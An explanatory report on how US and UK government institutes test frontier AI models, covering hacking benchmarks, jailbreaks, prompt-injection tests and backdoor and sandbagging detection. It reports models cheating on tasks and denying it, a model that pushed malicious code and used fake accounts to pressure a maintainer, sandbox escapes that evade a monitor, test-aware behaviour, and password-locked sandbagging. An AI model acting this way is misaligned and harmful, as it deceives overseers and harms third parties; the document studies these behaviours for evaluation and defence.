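CAISI, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST lists three comparison models: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The testing was described as joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and that only the American one gave biology results. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 a few weeks later. The table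 shows the hacking results for both models, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Model | US test: 40 public challenges | UK test: tasks at "apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| o1 | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

On the American test, 32.5% means 13 challenges solved and 35% means 14, so Sonnet and the best comparison model were one challenge apart. The result for o1 looks stronger, but it could still be luck. The model solved 18 challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved, so it solved four that the best comparison model did not. If two equally good models differ on four challenges, all four will favour the same model one time in eight.

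o1 scored ten points below the best comparison model in the British test and ten points above it in the American test. The institutes used different tasks and different software around the model, and o1's trouble with tools may have hurt it more in one test than in the other. If either government had tested alone, it might have drawn a confident conclusion that the other's results would have contradicted.

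CAISI tested AI development with tasks in which the model had to improve a small machine-learning program. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the best improvement that people had achieved. Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. In biology, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* noted that the model could match and at times surpass human experts when it had software for analysing genetic data.

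Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that CAISI tried got past the safeguards. UK AISI added some of its own and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards too. CAISI had another AI model judge whether each answer was harmful, because reading thousands of answers by hand would have taken too long. The technical report by US AISI (2024) includes the instructions for this automated grader and explains how the testers developed it. This matters because a grader that counts confident nonsense as real help would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

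### Testing the Mythos models in 2026

In the July 2026 test in which models acted against real people, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a larger version of the hidden-string task. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute's hacking tests usually included internet access at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of the 43 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 10% to 36%.

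In the worst case, according to AISI, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. A score that recorded only whether the model found the data would not have shown any of this behavior.

UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design them. Most testing resumed around the end of September. Any agency that tests models that act on their own would do well to make these changes before its first run, although restricting internet access makes a test less like a real attack.

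For its December report, UK AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

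### When a score misleads

These results for Mythos 5.2 come from a version with its safeguards off, so they do not show what customers can make the public model do. The opposite mistake, relying on a test of stronger safeguards than the public model has, is more dangerous. If the company loosens its filters before launch because they block too many harmless requests, an agency's earlier reassuring result no longer applies. In 2024 the two institutes specified that they had tested one version of Sonnet's safeguards. The only sure way to find out whether safeguards have changed is to repeat part of the test on the released model.

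Refusals can also be mistaken for inability, even in a version without safeguards. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of the runs, and UK AISI excluded those runs when it calculated the 45% score. If the institute had counted refusals as failures, the score would have been 45% of the remaining 36%, or about 16%. That is barely above the limit for earlier models, so the jump in skill would have disappeared. A report should still give both numbers, because the lower one measures how often this version escaped when told to.

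A model can also score too high by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on hacking tasks and found it in all five. Most of the models denied it when asked. In the server test, a model might find the string in a log file that the testers forgot to delete, without breaking into anything. The testers should therefore read successful attempts as closely as failures and not rely on the model's account of what it did.

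### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended), according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

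A clean record is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Finding no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs would normally rule out a rate above 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%. Even those 40 may not be typical, because something about them must have made them look less like a test.

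Counting written suspicions may also understate how often models recognise a test. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing down any working could presumably recognise a test silently too. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

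Anthropic looked for silent recognition by examining the model's internals. It had another model score each transcript from its behavioural tests on a scale of 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that recognising the test had influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% is compatible with UK AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how far to trust the other results.

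An agency can measure the effect by running two versions of the same scenario and comparing how often the model misbehaves in each. One version includes an obvious clue that it is a test, such as an invented company name, and the other leaves it out. With white-box access, the agency can also weaken the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

A more realistic test would avoid part of the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and confirmed no cases. None of the models could reliably distinguish transcripts of the simulation from records of real use. But these were older models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may detect clues that they missed.

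A model that believes it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, does not always behave better. During the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a closed environment and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that too readily decides it is in a simulation could make the same mistake in real use.

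Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations studied the same incident with far better access than most outsiders get. If they cannot agree, an agency with a week of black-box access is unlikely to settle such a question.

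### Whether the findings changed anything

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the testers found weaknesses before and after release. In one case, they got past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. Anthropic says it fixed this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic redesigned the filter system in response instead of blocking only that method.

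UK AISI's own measurements suggest that safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but the companies' own work may explain much of the improvement. Both the institute and the developers have an interest in presenting their cooperation as a success.

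There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because a government test went badly. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024 although testers could routinely bypass its safeguards, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. The release may have been reasonable, since other companies' models had the same weakness at the time, but it suggests that government tests have so far done more to improve filters than to determine whether a model is released.

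### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, according to Gizmodo, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework for the order, but the reports had still not resumed in November, so work on the order would explain only the first couple of months of the pause.

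One of the first objections came from a senator in the president's own party, the Republican Ted Budd. In a letter of 26 June, he asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise critical and wanted the two agencies to work together. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

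The centre was losing its leaders at the same time. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had both received Budd's letter. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

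On 8 November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That reporting is probably part of the same arrangement. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said the president had set up a task force on AI and commissioned a report on the risks from his science advisers.

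The official explanation is plausible, since several departments share responsibility for testing frontier models and a company that hears different things from each has good reason to complain. But better coordination does not require the centre to stop publishing.

The new arrangement also brings the testers closer to people with a stake in the results. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers, so it already takes part in decisions about who gets a model and when. If it has approved an early release, a bad test result could embarrass it. An informal reporting line makes any pressure on the testers harder to trace, because there may be no written record of who asked for what. Nobody has publicly shown that officials altered a finding, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if they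 did.

UK AISI is not independent of its government either, since it belongs to a department run by a minister who could presumably stop its reports too. For now it publishes its results, even the embarrassing account of how its own test got out of control.

### How much to publish

Some parts of a test should stay secret, such as working jailbreaks, questions that are classified or that the agency plans to reuse, and the company's design details. Most of what a reader needs to judge a test is far less sensitive. The 2024 reports gave the number of challenges and the comparison models, so anyone could work out that a single challenge separated Sonnet from its closest rival. Outsiders can also compare published results with other evidence, which they cannot do with a classified score. For example, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled everything public about the hacking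 skills of Mythos Preview, an early version of the model.

UK AISI sometimes publishes combined results for many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses research on more than 30 systems to describe how their abilities are changing. Combining results protects individual companies and may make them more willing to cooperate. However, it does not help a hospital choose between two models, and it prevents readers from seeing which developers have weak safeguards.

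For each model, an agency could instead publish a single page giving the version tested, the dates, the kind of access, the number of attempts, the comparison models, a broad result for each danger, and whether the developer fixed the problems the testers found. Little of this would help an attacker. The agency could publish the prompts that defeated the filters once they no longer work. Where even a broad result is classified, legislators with security clearances could read the full report and say publicly whether the agency's summary is accurate.

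## Testing without the developer's help

Once a closed model is on sale, an agency can open an account and start testing it the same day, even if the developer has turned the agency away. It can also examine the internals of open-weight models without anyone's permission, and read what companies and outside evaluators publish. UK AISI and CAISI study open-weight models even though they have agreements with closed-model developers.

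### Testing as a customer

*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the models' safeguards. A developer cannot easily dismiss such a result as artificial, since other customers might get the same answers. But a detailed plan does not by itself show how much the chatbot helped. To measure that, an agency would have to give one group of people a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare their plans.

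A year earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tested ten chatbots with CNN. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, bombings and assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the ten were willing to help and that only Claude reliably discouraged the users. The federal investigators later got past Claude's safeguards too. They may have asked more skilfully, or Anthropic may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime, but a customer has no way to tell which.

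*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers and found that most did not make clear which version of a model was running or which filters were in place. An agency can detect an unannounced update by asking the same harmless questions repeatedly, but it cannot tell from the answers whether the developer changed the model, its instructions or a filter.

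Tests of dangerous abilities also look like misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers enforcing their terms of service can suspend researchers' accounts, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. If an agency tests under its own name, the developer could recognise the account and treat it differently. If the agency uses false names, it probably breaks the terms of service and resembles the fraudsters who copy models. One compromise is for the agency to tell the developer in writing that it will run tests, without identifying the accounts.

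Usage limits and cost matter most for long tests. "The Last Ones" requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). If a developer capped an account at ten million tokens an hour, ten full-length attempts would take more than four days and cost $850. The 3,000 clean attempts needed to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 would cost up to $255,000.

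Customers with poor tools can also get worse results from a model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025 by combining a commercially available model with its own software. An agency that types questions into a chat window will therefore probably underestimate what a skilled attacker can do with the same product.

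### Testing open-weight models in full

With an open-weight model, the agency chooses the version and keeps it. It can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else sees the questions. It can also remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it, examine its activations, and adapt it to stand in for a closed model.

These tests are also useful in themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a reason to examine the models' internals as well as their answers.

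CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It compared three of them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost all of them, according to GovConExec. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American ones.

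CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, with enough detail to follow the method. The centre ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out errors in its setup. The table gives results from six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
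|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
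| Overall score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

The overall score comes from a method for marking school exams, which assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises with the student's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated every θ and δ from the results and rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time.

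On this scale V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old.

One could object that CAISI might have picked benchmarks that favoured American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary said the 2025 results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That is a good answer to the charge of picking them afterwards, but the mix still affects the result. DeepSeek's model was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 39 points behind in hacking, so a set with more mathematics would have shown a smaller gap. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test. PortBench is not public, which keeps its tasks out of training data but also prevents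 DeepSeek from checking the result.

The cost comparison is more debatable. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This comparison suits a buyer who wants a cheap American alternative, but it leaves out the expensive models against which DeepSeek looks best. UK AISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

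*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered another Moonshot model. The agencies first published it in July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. One benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, and the last stage is running arbitrary code on the target.

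| Result | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so an agency should not rely on the exact figure. The network also has no active defenders. The result still matters because it shows that a model whose weights were about to become public could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network by itself.

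To compare ability fairly, the agencies tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. The public versions of those models have the safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July, and NIST lists a newer assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. CAISI therefore kept reporting on Chinese open-weight models after officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports. The pause, which the press was still describing in November, must have been only partial, and may have applied mainly to tests of American closed models.

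Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gives defenders a little time, but anyone who downloads the weights afterwards can remove the safeguards.

### Inferring what a closed model can do

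If open-weight models usually follow closed ones by a steady interval, an agency can use them to learn something about a closed model it cannot test. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this lag for the research group Epoch AI on an index that combines many benchmarks. It had grown slightly, from an average of three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate to four. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk, from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven.

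Two later estimates also concern hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), UK AISI reported that an open-weight model had reached that level for the first time, in tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores the best closed models had already reached. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

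| What was compared | Open-weight model | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
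| Long network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking overall | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Long network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months | UK AISI |

The last lag depends on which release date is used, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but its weights only in November. Other differences come from the choice of tasks, and some from uncertainty in the scores. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. RUSI calls such lag figures widely cited but "proof-challenged".

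Estimates for biology are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model, scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with an average of 22.6% for people. This suggests that open-weight models have useful knowledge of viruses, but it doesn't show how far they trail closed ones. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

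An agency might use the lag to plan. Suppose that in July 2026 a health ministry wanted to know when criminals might have a freely available model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Adding UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months to the release date gives early October to early January, so hospitals would have had to repair their most exposed systems by October. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived within that period, so the forecast would have been right. But it could easily have been wrong, because UK AISI had cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring.

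The same estimate can badly mislead an agency that wants to know what a closed model can do now. If a developer had refused access that July, the agency might have tested Kimi K3 instead and found that it could not take full control of the target through any of the 41 browser flaws. Even if the agency knew that closed models were four to seven months ahead, it could not have inferred that the best of them could take full control through about half the flaws. To convert a lag in months into a difference in ability, an agency has to know how fast closed models are improving at that task, which this agency could not have observed without access.

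The way developers train open-weight models may add to the problem. The Decoder linked Kimi K3's weak hacking results to allegations that Moonshot had trained it on the answers of Anthropic's models. A model trained that way might learn to imitate its source in common situations but not to carry out a long attack. If so, an agency that judges a closed model by open-weight ones would underestimate it most on long attacks, which are among the tasks that concern the agency most.

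An open-weight model can give a lower limit on what closed models can do. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a certain network, the agency should assume that the newest closed models can too, at least with their safeguards off. If it can't, the agency has learned very little about the closed models. The lower limit applies only to that kind of task, since a closed model may be weaker than an open one at other tasks.

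### Using company reports and outsiders' findings

DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro shows why an agency has to check which tests a company chose as well as whether its numbers are right. CAISI reproduced the one result it tried to repeat, but DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made the model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did.

An agency can check a company's report on a closed model once the model is on sale. It can first repeat a published test that the model's filters do not block, using the company's settings. If its scores match the company's, it can then run a private test of the same skill. A much lower score on the private test suggests that the company chose favourable questions or that the questions were in the model's training data, although the private test may simply be harder.

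The agency should then look for tests the company left out. Z.ai reported no results on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for a user. CAISI tried 31 published attacks on GLM-5.2, with the instructions placed in emails, calendar entries and documents. The model appeared to resist the attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models but not as well as American closed ones. A customer can often run this kind of test on a closed model too, because the test measures whether the model protects its user and does not require a version without safeguards.

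A company's admission that its model is dangerous is usually better evidence than a reassurance, because the admission may drive away customers or attract regulators. But a warning can also advertise what a model can do, and Z.ai had reason to want people to know that its model was nearly as good at hacking as American ones.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a favourable result than the developer does, but they often depend on the developer for access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers decide whom to admit to their access programmes, and can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Before relying on an outside report, an agency should find out who chose and paid the evaluator, which version of the model it tested, and whether the developer could stop it from publishing.

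Even an independent evaluator may use a bad test. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and found that one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If two reports agree because they used the same flawed benchmark, the second adds little evidence. Agreement between a company's report, an outsider's test and the agency's own tests of the public service is much more convincing if all three used different tasks.

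### What only access can provide

All of these methods come too late to warn of a danger before release, since even companies' own reports rarely give full results much earlier. By the time even a quick evaluation of an open-weight model is finished, anyone could have copied the weights. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and published its findings nine days later. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. That would help companies decide whether to install a model, but it would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

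An agency also cannot check a company's claims about its internal safeguards from outside. Suppose a developer says that it monitors every AI agent its staff run and that only 40 employees can copy the weights. The agency could send a million prompts to the public service without learning whether either claim is true. Testing another company's open-weight model would not help, and the developer's own report may be the source of the claims. Outsiders usually find out only when a safeguard fails, as when a group of strangers got into Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor. To check sooner, the agency would have to inspect the company's systems and records.

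## Building a government's own models, tools and staff

An agency without access to a closed model can still build its own models. Some agencies build stand-ins, models with a planted flaw, to learn whether their tests would find it. Some governments pay for national models, which they can study and use without a foreign company's permission. An agency also needs software, computers and skilled people to do any testing. Governments have put far more money into national models and supercomputers than into testing, although a good stand-in or a few extra experienced testers would probably improve tests more.

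### Hidden triggers and the TrojAI programme

When testers find no hidden flaw in a model, they can't tell from that result alone whether the model has none or their search missed it. Airports face the same problem with baggage screeners, so they insert images of weapons into the X-ray display and count how many the screeners catch. An agency can check its methods in a similar way by planting flaws in a stand-in model. It usually starts from an open-weight model, since it has to change the weights, and trains it further to hide a skill, drop its refusals or misbehave in certain situations. One team records the changes, and another tries to work out what they were.

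The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, did this on a large scale in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. The programme dealt with trojans, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who poisons the training data of a network intrusion detector so that it ignores any traffic carrying a certain pattern. Organisations often buy or download models without seeing the training data, so IARPA wanted tools to inspect the finished model.

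NIST and three research laboratories trained 19,264 models for the programme and planted trojans in about half of them. They tried to make all the models accurate, because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one object for another looks much like one with a trojan. University and company researchers developed detectors on a public set of these models, packed each detector into a single file and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on models the researchers had never seen, on a machine cut off from the internet. IARPA wanted detection to be automatic, and researchers with copies of the test models could have identified the ones with trojans by hand.

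One of the programme's measures was the ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The researchers pursued two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in a large model the trace of a trojan becomes too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input, such as a small patch on a picture, that reliably makes the model give the wrong answer. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

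False alarms were a problem throughout. Some were ordinary errors, and others came from shortcuts that models had learned on their own. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this "natural trojan" just like a planted one. A detector that reports a natural trojan in a supposedly clean model loses points in the test, even though the fault is real.

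Only 194 of the models, about 1%, were large language models, and the largest had nine billion weights. The programme could only start work on them after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible text triggers to search through, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Removing a trojan without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem.

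An agency can't run a TrojAI detector on a frontier model, because researchers built the detectors for much smaller models and the detectors need the model's weights. NIST's test design is easier to reuse, because an agency can use planted flaws, unseen test models and automatic scoring to check whether almost any detection method works.

### UK AISI's auditing games

UK AISI built stand-ins for a problem closer to its own work, sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. If a model sandbags on a hacking test, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games that the institute ran with the non-profit FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. In each game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which models were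 sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team made its sandbaggers by "password-locking", which means training a model to perform badly unless the input contains a certain password. Entering the password then showed that the model still had the skill. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

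After an easy practice game, the red team tried hard to win the final one. It built Cedar from Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and trained it to imitate a Llama model with 8 billion. Cedar learned to copy the small model's probabilities for every possible next token as well as the words it produced, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it.

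Oak, made from the same Llama model, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a two-space indent in the description of its tools, which made it do its best, whereas it did badly with the usual four-space indent. The red team also gave several models harmless oddities to raise false suspicions.

The blue team received the weights, the test transcripts and a small Llama model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, or one working week for four people, about as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked examples. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

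| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Confidence, phase one | Confidence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Added double negatives and repetition | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Hid its hacking ability, added Baobab's oddities | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

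The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. These results show that the blue team did not reliably detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues describe them as worse than chance, but five models are too few to show that, because tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time.

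Fine-tuning worked much better at recovering hidden ability. Training on one correct worked example restored every sandbagger's full performance, but the example had to come from the kind of task on which the model was sandbagging. The blue team missed Oak in the second phase partly because it ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking tasks. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning would probably have exposed Oak.

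Some honest models also improved after one example, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an agency that only wants to know what a model can do, because it can fine-tune the model before measuring it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now.

Detectors trained on the models' activations did better than transcript reading, but the double negatives set off false alarms. The blue team had seen some correct warnings but did not trust the detectors enough to rely on them. It had no good way to tell correct warnings from false ones before the red team revealed the answers.

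### National models in Switzerland, the United States and Britain

A country can run and alter a national model without anyone's permission, so it still has a model to use if a foreign supplier withdraws. National models vary in how much of the work the country does itself and how much outsiders can see.

Switzerland's Apertus is among the most open of these models. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even where older collections included their pages. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

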